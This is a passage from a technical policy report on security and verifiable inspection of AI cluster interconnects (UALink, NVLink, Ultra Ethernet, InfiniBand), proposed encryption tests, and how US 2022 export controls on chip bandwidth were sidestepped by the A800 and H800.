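UALink also has a simpler way to separate customers. An operator can divide a pod into virtual pods, groups of accelerators that can communicate only with each other. Each port on a UALink switch connects to one accelerator. The operator divides every switch's ports into non-overlapping sets, and the switch blocks messages between sets.

Dividing a pod into virtual pods also limits the spread of faults. According to the UALink Consortium's *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview* (2025), an error in one virtual pod doesn't affect the others, and resetting the ports should normally be enough for recovery. However, an internal switch fault may force every customer in the pod to restart.

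The switch hardware enforces a partition that software sets. The infrastructure provider would normally run the pod controller, the program that manages the virtual pods. A customer who trusts the provider can rely on the partition alone, but any other customer also needs UALinkSec, so that a wrongly configured switch would deliver only unreadable data to a neighbour. Kalyanasundharam's paper doesn't describe a signed report that a customer could use to confirm the partition.

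Both mechanisms work only within a pod. UALink 1.0 was designed for one to four racks with cables shorter than four metres, and the scale-out network handles communication between pods.

### The April 2026 releases

In April 2026 the consortium published version 2.0 of the common specification, along with separate documents on the lower layers, chiplets (small chips combined in one package) and management.

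Version 2.0 adds in-network compute, in which switches help combine data. This is hard to reconcile with encryption from accelerator to accelerator, since a switch has to read data to combine them. The short summary in UALink Consortium's *Specifications* lists lower latency and less traffic as benefits but doesn't mention keys. Anyone who relies on version 1.0's promise about the switch should check whether it still holds when this feature is on.

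The Manageability Specification 1.0 matters most for monitoring. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support and 200G Performance* summarises it as centralised control and telemetry through standard interfaces. The consortium had presented the arrangement in August 2025, with the pod controller at the centre. On each server, a management program reports on the accelerators through Redfish, DMTF's standard interface for managing servers. On each switch, another program uses gNMI, a protocol for reporting the state of network equipment and changing its settings. YANG is a language for defining those settings and measurements, and SAI is a common programming interface to the switch chip. A work plan that DMTF (2026) agreed with the consortium scheduled the necessary additions to Redfish for the first quarter of 2026.

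Neither summary names a measurement that every product must report. Redfish and gNMI define how a controller requests a counter, but a device with very few counters can still respond in the right format. An inspector would probably want the bytes sent through each port, the state of each link, the current partition and whether UALinkSec is on with authentication. A rule would have to list these items, because a device can be "manageable through gNMI" without reporting any of them.

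The switch's management program runs on a processor beside the switch chip. The operator normally controls that processor and could alter the telemetry, which makes it weak evidence against the operator. Kalyanasundharam's example of a pod includes a TPM, a small security chip that can sign a record of what software has started, on each switch platform. With a TPM, a verifier could at least check that an approved management program was running, but the example shows a possible set-up, not a requirement.

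### No certificate to ask for yet

UALink does not seem to have a working conformance programme. StorageNewsletter reported in its coverage of the April releases that the consortium planned to introduce compliance and interoperability programmes and was inviting companies to help develop them. There is no sign of a launch since.

Converge Digest's *Keysight launches 200 Gbps UALink transmitter test solution* (2025) describes a tool that measures the quality of the electrical signal a chip sends. A chip could pass that test without implementing UALinkSec.

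The closest thing to a security test is certification under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which Synopsys advertises support for. A certificate would give some assurance that a module implements its algorithms correctly and protects its keys, but it would not show that modules from different makers work together.

One reason for the delay is that no UALink 1.0 hardware existed as of April 2026, according to ServerNews. The consortium's chairman, Kurtis Bowman, expected chips to reach laboratories in the second half of that year and go on sale in 2027. He expected the consortium to have published version 3.0 by then.

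The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification* (2025) is open only in a limited sense. Anyone can download it, but its terms allow use only for evaluation inside the organisation that downloaded it. They forbid derivative works, grant no right to build anything, and cap the consortium's liability at $1,000. A public body could read the specification first, but would probably have to join the consortium or negotiate permission before turning it into its own test suite.

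### NVLink from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA has changed its approach to NVLink with each generation of GPU. The most useful independent account is Yin and Wang's *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), though they work for Phala, a company that offers confidential computing and so has an interest in the subject.

On Hopper, a customer who needed several GPUs in confidential mode used an arrangement called Protected PCIe. The provider assigned the whole group of connected GPUs to that customer and treated the NVLink network between them as private because nobody else was using it. This wasted GPUs, since a customer who needed only two had to occupy the entire group.

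On Blackwell, several customers can share the network. The operator can divide a server with eight B300 GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs and give each partition to a different customer. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode encrypts the NVLink traffic between GPUs, and that a GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

Yin and Wang tested this by running isolated customers side by side on separate partitions. They measured 510 GB/s between two GPUs inside one confidential virtual machine. A single program moving data from the processor to a GPU reached only about 11 GB/s in confidential mode, against 55 GB/s without it. So the slow path described in the previous section does not hold back traffic between GPUs in the same way. They had the machine for a limited time and report single runs, which is enough to show that the feature works but not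 to measure precisely how much it slows things down.

They also found that a customer can't obtain a signed statement of which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator has configured it, or what routes it has programmed into the NVLink switches. Fabric Manager sets up those switches and runs on the host, under the operator's control.

| What a customer on a shared B300 server wants to know | Evidence available |
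|---|---|
| Is my virtual machine in a genuine trusted execution environment? | Signed report, resting on Intel's certificates |
| Is my GPU genuine and in confidential mode? | Signed report, resting on NVIDIA's certificates |
| Is the NVLink network working? | Status visible from inside the virtual machine |
| Is the operator running an unmodified Fabric Manager? | None |
| Do the switches keep my traffic within my partition? | No signed evidence |
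| Do the NVLink circuits encrypt as described? | NVIDIA's word |

The gap is more serious if the switches decrypt the traffic, for example to do some of the summing. If they don't, a badly programmed switch could lose or misdirect data but not reveal it. Customers should get a clear answer from NVIDIA on whether the switches decrypt traffic before relying on the claim that it is encrypted.

A signed report cannot settle the last row of the table, because a device can report its settings accurately and still fail to protect the link, as the flaws in IDE showed. UALink buyers face the same problem with any particular chip, but they can compare the chip's behaviour with a specification that its maker did not write alone, and can in principle buy from another supplier.

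NVIDIA presented Rubin in January 2026 as its first platform with confidential computing across an entire rack, including the NVLink connections among all 72 GPUs. If the rack's attestation covers the switches' management program and routes, customers could check them for the first time. If it covers only processors and GPUs, customers would have to trust the operator's configuration of a much larger network.

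Even complete attestation would not be enough for some purposes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for defending AI systems against the most capable states, including encryption between accelerators. It objects that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the processor's trusted execution environment rather than on the accelerator itself, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Kalyanasundharam, by contrast, says UALinkSec is mainly meant to defend against a physical adversary. On paper, this is an advantage of the open design, but it covers only the link, so data inside the accelerator need separate protection.

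### The move to Ethernet

UALinkSec may never protect many links in the form the consortium planned. AMD's partners showed the first Helios racks, each with 72 accelerators and a nominal total bandwidth of 260 TB/s, at the Computex trade fair in 2026. All the racks sent the UALink protocol over Ethernet. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) suggests that dedicated UALink switches were not ready. Ethernet let AMD use switches and cables that data centres already use, at the risk of longer and less predictable delays. AMD still planned to release Helios systems with native UALink later.

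In December 2026, Marvell stopped developing the custom UALink switches it had offered customers. Its chief executive, Matt Murphy, told investors that "there is no longer a market for dedicated UAL switches", because leading customers had chosen Ethernet. Marvell will still support the UALink protocol on Ethernet equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026), Astera Labs is the only prominent independent company left to build native switches.

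Murphy's verdict deserves some caution because Marvell sells Ethernet switches and has moved its UALink engineers to work on them. But Marvell also designs accelerators for other companies, so its choice affects what those chips will connect to.

Many of UALink's founders, including AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft, now also support Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), as do Marvell and NVIDIA. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, started ESUN in October 2025. ESUN aims to standardise how Ethernet equipment delivers data between accelerators quickly and reliably, and how it controls the flow when a receiver can't keep up. It doesn't prescribe the protocol that accelerators use to read and write each other's memory, so UALink or a competing protocol could run on top of it.

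Tom's Hardware does not mention encryption in its description of ESUN's scope. Encryption could still be in scope, but a buyer shouldn't assume that "ESUN-compatible" implies any protection.

### Does UALinkSec survive the change?

The design of UALinkSec suggests that it could also protect UALink traffic sent over Ethernet. The Synopsys module connects at the interface between the protocol layer and the transaction layer, so it encrypts requests and responses before the lower layers pack them for transmission. UALink over Ethernet keeps the protocol and replaces the equipment underneath, so an accelerator could encrypt a request as before and send it over Ethernet. The consortium also separated the lower layers from the common specification, which lets the physical link change without a rewrite of everything above it.

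This doesn't prove that anyone has implemented UALinkSec over Ethernet. An Ethernet version needs a way to carry the counters and check values, and both accelerators must contain the UALinkSec circuits, which chip designers can leave out. The published descriptions of Helios cover bandwidth, cost and delay, but not link encryption. Until AMD documents the feature, customers can fairly assume that Helios could support UALinkSec, but they would have to ask whether it does.

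Ethernet has its own security methods, but they don't necessarily offer the same protection as UALinkSec. MACsec, a long-established standard, usually encrypts each cable separately, so the switch decrypts a packet, reads it and encrypts it again for the next cable. This stops a spy on the cable, but it doesn't protect a customer from whoever controls the switch, as UALinkSec was partly meant to do. Another candidate is Ultra Ethernet's security layer, which comes from the scale-out network.

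### When a requirement loses its carrier

If a regulator had required UALinkSec on scale-up links in large training clusters in April 2025, the security goal would have remained sensible throughout, but the rule would have excluded every NVIDIA cluster from the start. A year later, no operator could have bought the hardware to comply. The regulator would then have had to decide whether UALink over Ethernet, as used in AMD's first racks, counted. By December, one of the few companies making the necessary switches would have abandoned them.

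A more durable rule would describe the protection itself. It would require accelerators to encrypt and authenticate all data they send each other, reject replayed messages, keep the keys away from the switches, and report these settings in a signed statement. UALinkSec with its options turned on could meet most of these requirements, and so could an NVLink or Ethernet product if its maker supplied the evidence.

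Such wording is hard to test against. Each protocol has its own packet formats and failure cases, so a tester needs a separate procedure for each one and can't examine "encryption" in general. The rule should probably state the required protection and leave the list of accepted protocols to an annex that can be updated quickly. Even then, timing is difficult. The SL5 standard warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that buyers must approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed. UALink lost a major switch supplier about two and a half years after it was announced, before its first chips were due on sale.

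The rule would also have to define a scale-up link without naming a brand. Xu and colleagues argue against any fixed number of accelerators and instead define a network's effective scale as the number of accelerators over which it can sustain the bandwidth and delay that the workload needs. Engineers can use that definition, but an inspector would get a different answer for each workload. An inspector also couldn't rely on the type of switch, because with the move to Ethernet the same family of switches may now serve both the scale-up and the scale-out network. A rule that covered every link between accelerators, whatever its speed, would avoid the need to define a scale-up link, but it would also include the slower network between racks.

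## Ultra Ethernet and InfiniBand: security and testing across racks

Gradients that leave a rack cross the scale-out network, where they pass through network cards, long fibres and several layers of switches. More people can reach this equipment than can reach the copper inside a rack, and customers in a shared data centre may use the same switches. Most large clusters run either InfiniBand, which NVIDIA sells, or Ethernet with the RoCE protocol (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). Ultra Ethernet is a newer open standard that could replace RoCE and includes its own encryption.

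### Memory access without the operating system

All three use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine writes into another's memory without involving its operating system. The receiving program first registers an area of memory with its network card, and the card issues a memory key, a number that grants access to it. The program sends the area's address and the key to its partner. The partner's card can then send packets that contain both, and the receiving card checks them and writes the data straight into memory, which can be a GPU's. Skipping the operating system saves time on every message and leaves the processor free for other work.

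It also leaves the card's check as the only barrier. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) gives the layout of a RoCE packet, which contains the number of the receiving queue pair (the card's record of one connection), a sequence number, the memory address, the memory key, the data length and a checksum. RoCE encrypts none of these, and the checksum uses no secret, so an attacker who can read one packet has most of what they need to forge another.

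This is largely because engineers designed InfiniBand for supercomputers and similar machines, where one organisation usually owned all the equipment and kept it in a locked room, and low latency mattered more than protection from other users. RoCE then carried the same kind of message over Ethernet, which data centres share among many customers.

InfiniBand's keys work more like labels and passwords than like encryption. A partition key marks the group that a packet belongs to; NVIDIA compares partitions to VLANs, the usual way of dividing one Ethernet network into several. A management key protects a port's settings. At the lowest protection level, a device includes the key in its reply to a request for port information. A device refuses every command sent without the key only at the two highest levels. A requirement to use management keys would therefore be poor unless it also named the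 protection level.

### What researchers found and what has changed

The security design in the Ultra Ethernet specification, first published in June 2025 (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025), draws on two academic projects, ReDMArk and sRDMA. ReDMArk examined InfiniBand and RoCE cards and found that attackers on the network or on another machine in the cluster could forge packets, access memory without permission, and disrupt other users' connections. Some cards made this easier by issuing predictable memory keys. sRDMA proposed a remedy in which the network cards authenticate packets with secret keys and can also encrypt them.

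Some of the weaknesses now have fixes, though an operator has to turn them on. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand management software describes a separate management key for each port, a check for forged source addresses, and keys that restrict who may register a service. These options make it harder to take over the network, but they don't hide the data.

Ethernet card makers have added their own encryption to RoCE. *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) describes an 800 Gb/s Broadcom card that encrypts traffic with a method based on Google's PSP protocol. The card also checks its firmware at start-up and supports SPDM, the attestation protocol used on PCIe.

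### Secure domains and derived keys

The founders of Ultra Ethernet considered standardising an existing RoCE variant. By January 2023 they had decided instead to build a new protocol that combined supercomputing features with data-centre methods for security and congestion control, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). The Ultra Ethernet Consortium lists version 1.0.3, of 16 July 2026, as current. The security design has not changed since version 1.0. Later releases added a few features elsewhere but only corrected or clarified details in the security part.

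The standard's optional encryption runs from one network card to another, and the design treats every switch in between as untrusted. Cards that use the encryption belong to a secure domain, a group that shares one secret key. A domain manager admits members, gives each one an identifier, and distributes and replaces the keys.

The alternative, a separate key for every pair of cards, scales badly. A cluster with *n* endpoints has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 endpoints would need

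100,000 × 99,999 / 2 = 4,999,950,000

keys, or about 5 billion. Each card would have to store 99,999 of them, some 3.2 MB at 32 bytes each, and find the right one for every packet. Replacing one broken card would mean updating all the others. PSP solves half of the problem, since a receiver can compute its keys from a single primary key, but each sender still has to store a key for every connection.

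In Ultra Ethernet's "cluster" mode, both ends compute their keys. Each card stores the group key *G* and derives the working key of a sender *s* with a one-way function:

*K*ₛ = KDF(*G*, epoch, rekey, *s*)

The epoch is a number that the manager raises when, for example, a card's packet count is lost. The rekey value comes from the packet counter. The receiver reads all three inputs from the packet, computes the same key and decrypts the data. However large the cluster is, a card in a single domain therefore needs only one 32-byte group key, or two while the manager is replacing the old one.

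Separate working keys prevent senders from reusing each other's packet numbers under the same key, since every sender counts its own packets from zero. The simpler "direct" mode, the only one that a card with this feature must support, uses the group key itself, so it has to distinguish the senders' packet numbers in another way, normally by including the sender's identifier.

A third mode, for a server with many clients, gives each client only its own derived key. *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft for the internet's standards body, proposes a similar saving for IPsec, an older protocol that encrypts traffic between pairs of machines.

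### Protecting a packet and changing the key

The sending card encrypts the data using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and adds a 128-bit check value that also covers unencrypted headers. The packet number contains a 16-bit epoch and a 48-bit counter, and the card must never reuse a combination of the two under the same key. A card that loses its counter in a power cut must get a new epoch from the manager before it sends anything.

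Each key is safe for only a limited number of packets. In the consortium's discussions, the limit ranged from 2²⁷ to 2³⁴·⁵, depending on assumptions about the attacker. An endpoint sending 4,096-byte packets at 1.6 Tb/s, the rate available to one Rubin GPU, would transmit about 49 million packets a second. It would reach the lower limit in under three seconds and the higher one in about eight minutes. A manager could hardly distribute new keys to 100,000 cards every three seconds. Cluster mode avoids the need for this because the rekey value changes as the counter rises, and both ends then derive a new working key without exchanging messages. In the specification's example, this happens every 2³² packets, or about every 88 seconds at that rate. Operators can set a shorter interval to stay within the stricter limit.

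Replacing the group key itself takes longer:

1. The manager sends the new key to every card in the domain.
2. Each card stores it in a second slot and accepts packets under either key.
3. All cards start sending under the new key, and their counters return to zero.
4. After a transition period the cards stop accepting the old key.

Protection against replay depends on the type of delivery. The encryption layer relies on the layer above it, which numbers the packets of each connection. The two general-purpose reliable services can use these numbers to detect a repeated packet, even when packets arrive out of order. The receiver also rejects attempts to reopen an old connection by resending its first packet.

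A third service drops some of this record-keeping for operations that are harmless to repeat, such as writing the same value to the same place twice. The specification describes this service as inherently vulnerable to replay. If an attacker resends an old gradient after a newer one has arrived, the old values overwrite the new ones. Operators can disable the service, and a rule against sabotage should probably require them to do so. The fourth service offers no reliability, so applications have to detect replays themselves.

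Attackers can also disrupt a domain without breaking the encryption. A card must drop all packets in a domain once it counts too many failed authentication checks, which limits how many guesses an attacker can make. An attacker who injects enough bad packets could presumably trigger that shutdown on purpose. Congestion signals from switches are not authenticated, so an attacker who controls a switch can slow traffic down.

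### What one compromised member exposes

In cluster mode, anyone who extracts the group key *G* from one card can derive every other member's key, because the packets carry the other inputs unencrypted. They can then forge packets from any member and read all of the domain's traffic, including any recorded since the manager last installed an unrelated group key. Automatic changes of working key don't prevent this, because they all start from *G*.

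If each pair of cards had a separate key, the same theft would expose only the compromised card's own traffic. Group keys don't limit the exposure in this way, but they scale better. The specification requires cards to keep their keys in secure storage. It also states that the protocol cannot defend against an attacker inside the trusted part of the card.

An operator can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each customer or job its own domain. This works well for a cloud provider with hundreds of small customers, but it helps less with a frontier training run, which may be one job on 100,000 accelerators and, in the simplest arrangement, one domain. An attacker would then have the most places from which to steal the key to the most valuable traffic. To expel a compromised card, the manager has to either give a new key to every other card in the domain or move those cards to a new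 domain.

The same property could make inspection easier. If a cluster used a separate key for each pair, an inspector might need billions of keys to read recordings of its traffic. With group keys, the inspector would need only one key per domain for each rotation. The inspector should receive each key only after the cluster has stopped using it, because anyone who holds a current group key can also forge traffic.

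### MACsec protects the cable, Ultra Ethernet the route

Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* explains that MACsec, Ethernet's older encryption standard, mainly protects direct connections between ports. A packet between two racks typically passes through three switches, two at the edge of the network and one in the middle. With MACsec on every cable, all three switches can read the packet. In a larger network with another layer of switches, the packet can pass through five switches that can read it.

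| The attacker controls | MACsec on every cable | Ultra Ethernet in cluster mode |
|---|---|---|
| A tap on one fibre | Sees volume and timing on that cable | Also sees which endpoints communicate |
| A switch | Reads and can alter everything passing through | Sees the addresses; can delay or drop packets, but not read or forge them |
| The keys in one network card | Reads that card's traffic | Reads the whole domain's traffic |

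MACsec is better in the first and last rows. It encrypts the network addresses as well as the data, while Ultra Ethernet must leave the addresses readable for the switches. MACsec also lets a switch add up gradients in transit, which card-to-card encryption prevents. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends using several protocols together. An operator worried about both switches and fibre taps could run MACsec on the cables underneath Ultra Ethernet's encryption, but this would require a second set of keys.

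If a cluster uses only MACsec, an outside verifier could read the traffic with an approved device inside or beside a switch, without any help from the network cards. With Ultra Ethernet's encryption, the verifier would need the domain's keys to read it.

### Profiles and products

Ultra Ethernet has three profiles, or sets of features, for different kinds of buyers: AI Base, AI Full and HPC (high-performance computing). A card's profile determines which operations software can expect from it. For example, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) assign AI Full an operation that changes a remote value only if that value matches an expected one.

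An Ultra Ethernet profile doesn't seem to determine whether a network card encrypts traffic. The binding rules on profiles have eight headings, including packet formats, ordering and congestion control, but none is about encryption. The authorisation heading concerns which job may use which memory. A buyer who asks for "AI Full" should therefore ask separately for the security layer.

A card with the security layer must still be able to carry encrypted and unencrypted services at the same time. This helps operators who are moving to encryption gradually, but it means that a fully compliant card can send gradients unencrypted. Enforcing a rule that all traffic be encrypted would therefore require evidence of how each card is configured, as well as what it supports. The standard doesn't define that evidence, since it leaves attestation, card authentication and key distribution to manufacturers.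 Cards from two manufacturers may need extra software to get keys from the same key manager, even if they encrypt packets in the same way.

The Linux Foundation's *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale*, the launch announcement of June 2025, describes the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's compliance programmes as "already in progress". No public register of certified products seems to have followed, so buyers currently have to rely mostly on manufacturers' claims and demonstrations.

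Vendors' claims about Ultra Ethernet cover different things. AMD calls its Pollara 400 card "Ultra Ethernet ready", but Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet* says only that the card supports many of the standard's features. In March 2026, Carroll's *Ultra Ethernet Consortium Releases Specification 1.0* linked to news that Broadcom and the test-equipment maker Keysight had validated Ultra Ethernet at 800 Gb/s. Rambus sells chip designs specifically for the security layer, at up to 1.6 Tb/s, but this doesn't show that data centres are using cards built from them.

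Broadcom's Thor Ultra shows that the labels can mislead. Shah describes an enhanced form of RoCE and encryption based on PSP, but doesn't mention Ultra Ethernet's own security layer. The card may protect data well, but a rule that named only the Ultra Ethernet method would exclude it. Lockwood also reports that Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI developed their own protocol, MRC, with similar features, and Shah presents Broadcom's enhanced RoCE as an extension of MRC. Ultra Ethernet could therefore face the same problem as UALink, with large customers choosing something else.

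The licence for the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) lets anyone copy and redistribute the text with attribution, but not distribute altered versions. A regulator could therefore reproduce the rules in full, which UALink's evaluation terms would not allow.

### What a reproducible test looks like

The document by Calabria and colleagues is one of the most detailed public test plans for these networks. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The group, from Cisco, Huawei, Apple and a consultancy, submitted it as individuals, and the IETF has not adopted it. The latest version found is number 04, from August 2026, which expires on 13 February 2027. It is the third revision since the April version, so citations should include the version number.

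The draft defines the system under test as the switches and links between one network card and another, excluding NVLink, PCIe and the accelerators. It describes three reference layouts: one with two layers of switches, one with three, and one with a separate edge switch for each of a server's network cards.

The test traffic imitates training. In the gradient exchange test, 8 to 1,024 accelerators combine messages of 1 MB to 4 GB, at least 100 times for each message size and number of accelerators. The tester repeats this with three methods of spreading traffic over parallel paths. Other tests break links, overload one receiver with up to 64 senders, run two training jobs at once, or keep the network at 80% of its maximum load for 24 hours.

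The main measure compares the time a job takes with the time it would take on a perfect network. For *I* rounds, each with a computing time *C* and an exchange of *S* bytes over a connection of *B* bits per second, the ideal time is

*T* = *I* × (*C* + 8*Sa*/*B*)

where *a* is a fixed factor for the type of exchange. Suppose 128 accelerators with 400 Gb/s each compute for 100 milliseconds and then exchange 1 GB, a thousand times over. With the usual factor for a gradient exchange, 2 × 127/128, each exchange takes 40 milliseconds and the ideal total is about 140 seconds. If the real job takes 150 seconds, the ratio is 1.07.

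The report must list every switch, card, cable type and firmware version, along with the settings and any departures from the procedure, and state how much the results varied between runs. It must also confirm which method the software actually used to combine the gradients, because the software can switch methods by itself. Two results count as directly comparable only if seven conditions match, including the number of accelerators and the speed of their connections.

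The draft mentions encryption only once, where it requires testers to record whether group-key encryption was on during gradient exchanges over Ultra Ethernet. This rule is useful because reports can omit that detail. Shah, for example, reports that 16 GPUs reached about 96% of the maximum speed in such an exchange, but does not say whether encryption was on. However, encryption is not among the draft's seven conditions for a fair comparison, so a vendor could meet all seven while comparing its own unencrypted network with a competitor's encrypted one. Adding encryption as an eighth condition would be a simple improvement.

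### What a security test would have to add

A network could perform perfectly in all of these measurements while sending every gradient unencrypted. The draft's security section deals mostly with keeping the test equipment away from live networks. A security test could reuse the draft's layouts, traffic and reporting rules, but it would have to cover the network cards, which do the encryption and which the draft excludes from what it tests. It would also need pass and fail criteria, which the responsible IETF group's charter doesn't allow the group to set.

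The Ultra Ethernet specification supplies much of the content. At a minimum, a tester could:

1. **Check the keys.** Load a published test key and compare the derived working key with the published answer. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) show why this matters: they correct the key-derivation pseudocode to match the reference software. A card built from the earlier text might derive different keys from its neighbours.
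2. **Look for readable data.** Send a known pattern during a gradient exchange, record the packets at a switch and search for the pattern.
3. **Alter packets.** Change one bit at a time in the data and the protected headers. The receiver should drop and count every altered packet.
4. **Replay packets.** Resend recorded packets during a connection, after it closes and after a change of epoch, separately for each of the four delivery services.
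5. **Remove a member.** Rotate the key without one card, then check that this card can neither read nor send valid traffic.
6. **Force the limits.** Restart a card in the middle of a run, and push another past its packet limit. Neither may reuse a packet number under the same key.
7. **Try to bypass encryption.** Request an unencrypted connection while the policy forbids it. The standard allows such connections, so the tester has to state which setting or device should block them.

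Some of the necessary tools exist. According to *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)*, Rambus' circuit can run the US standards institute's test cases for encryption and keeps the security counts that the standard requires. The second, third and fourth tests need only network access, so an independent laboratory could run them without the manufacturer's help. Loading and rotating test keys requires a domain manager. Each manufacturer can design its own, so the laboratory would have to test the manager as well as the card.

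The tester should then repeat the draft's performance measurements on the same equipment with encryption on and off. This would show buyers how much encryption slows training, which the published figures for confidential computing on single servers don't show. The tests must be done in a laboratory because the draft forbids running them on production networks. To apply the results to a working cluster, an inspector would need a signed report from each installed card confirming that it runs the tested firmware with encryption on. Ultra Ethernet has no standard format for such a report.

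## The United States' 2022 export limit on bandwidth between chips

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began to require a licence for sending certain AI chips to China. It intended to refuse most applications. Whether a chip needed a licence depended partly on how quickly it could exchange data with other chips.

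### Two conditions joined by "and"

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if both its links and its arithmetic met speed thresholds.

The threshold for the links was a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s, counting both directions across all of a chip's inputs and outputs, so PCIe counts as well as NVLink. The total excludes transfers to and from volatile memory, the working memory beside the processor, which are much faster than transfers over any link between chips.

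For the arithmetic, BIS used a score. The exporter multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip supports several formats, the highest score counts. With *B* for the transfer rate and *P* for the score, the rule required a licence if

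*B* ≥ 600 GB/s and *P* ≥ 4,800

Because the rule joined its two thresholds with "and", chip makers could avoid the control by lowering either number below its threshold. BIS used "or" in a second, much lower tier, which covered chips with a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s or a speed of at least 8 trillion operations per second. Slowing the links alone would not have taken an AI accelerator out of that tier, but the tier was for anti-terrorism controls on countries such as Iran and North Korea and did not create the new licence requirement for China.

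Both thresholds for China were close to the specifications of NVIDIA's A100, then two years old. The A100 has 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992.

### The A800 and the H800

NVIDIA kept its chips' computing speed for AI but slowed the links between them. The A800 was an A100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and the H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA cut NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s on the H100 to 400 GB/s on the H800. It also reports that NVIDIA reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit calculations, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

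| Chip | Processing score | NVLink, both directions | Above both 2022 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |

The H800's PCIe connection adds at most 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is still under the limit. So a Chinese company could buy an H800, but not an A100, without this licence, even though the H800's processing score was about three times the A100's.

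The H800's slower links noticeably lengthen the exchange of gradients. Suppose two servers with eight GPUs each train the 36-billion-parameter model from the two-rack example. Each GPU handles an eighth of the 72 GB gradient list, or 9 GB. It sends 63 GB to its neighbours before the servers exchange their sums and another 63 GB afterwards. At full speed, these two transfers take a total of 0.28 seconds on H100s, which send 450 GB/s in each direction, and 0.63 seconds on H800s, which send 200 GB/s. The exchange between the servers adds 0.18 seconds on either chip, assuming one 400 Gb/s network card per GPU. The whole exchange therefore takes 0.81 seconds on H800s, compared with 0.46 on H100s. Developers can hide much of this delay by letting the GPUs calculate while the data move.

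### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

The best-documented large training run on these chips produced DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, eight to a server (DeepSeek, 2024). The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts, so it uses 37 billion parameters per token.

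The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Most of that went into the main stage, in which the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of 250 billion operations per token, which puts the main stage at about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek puts the cost of the full training at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, though it is often quoted as the cost of the model.

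Several design choices reduced the load on the links:

- DeepSeek did not split single layers over several GPUs (tensor parallelism), which Zhao and colleagues describe as inefficient with the reduced NVLink bandwidth.
- It limited where a token could go. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and these could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek allowed at most four. A token crosses the InfiniBand network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs there.
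- It wrote a training schedule, DualPipe, that runs calculations and communication at the same time. Without it, the GPUs would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.
- It sent tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format, which halved that part of the traffic.
- It reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processor units for handling communication, so about 15% of the units were not available for training calculations.

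In DeepSeek's own tests, the resulting chat model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models at the time. Limiting each chip's link bandwidth to 600 GB/s therefore did not prevent a well-organised developer from training a competitive model.

It's harder to say how much the limit slowed DeepSeek down, because nobody has published the same run on H100s. Most of the engineering in the list deals with the InfiniBand network rather than the NVLink connections that NVIDIA had slowed. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards in each server as compensation for the lost NVLink bandwidth, but NVIDIA's own H100 servers also have eight such cards. A developer with unrestricted H100s would have met much the same bottleneck between servers.

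The run also does not show that training works over slow links in general. The H800 still had two-thirds of the A100's NVLink bandwidth, and every GPU could send 50 GB/s to other servers. The run gives no evidence about training at 1 GB/s.

### Why the 2023 rule dropped the bandwidth condition

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its 2022 definition of controlled chips. Its press release announced that it had removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion on the basis of public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had worked. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains more specifically that BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 definition were nearly as good for training AI models as those inside it. This description fits the A800 and H800, although the explanation does not name them.

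Under the new rule, a data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more required a licence, however slow its links. The rule therefore covered both the A800 and the H800. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called the new test a "bright line".

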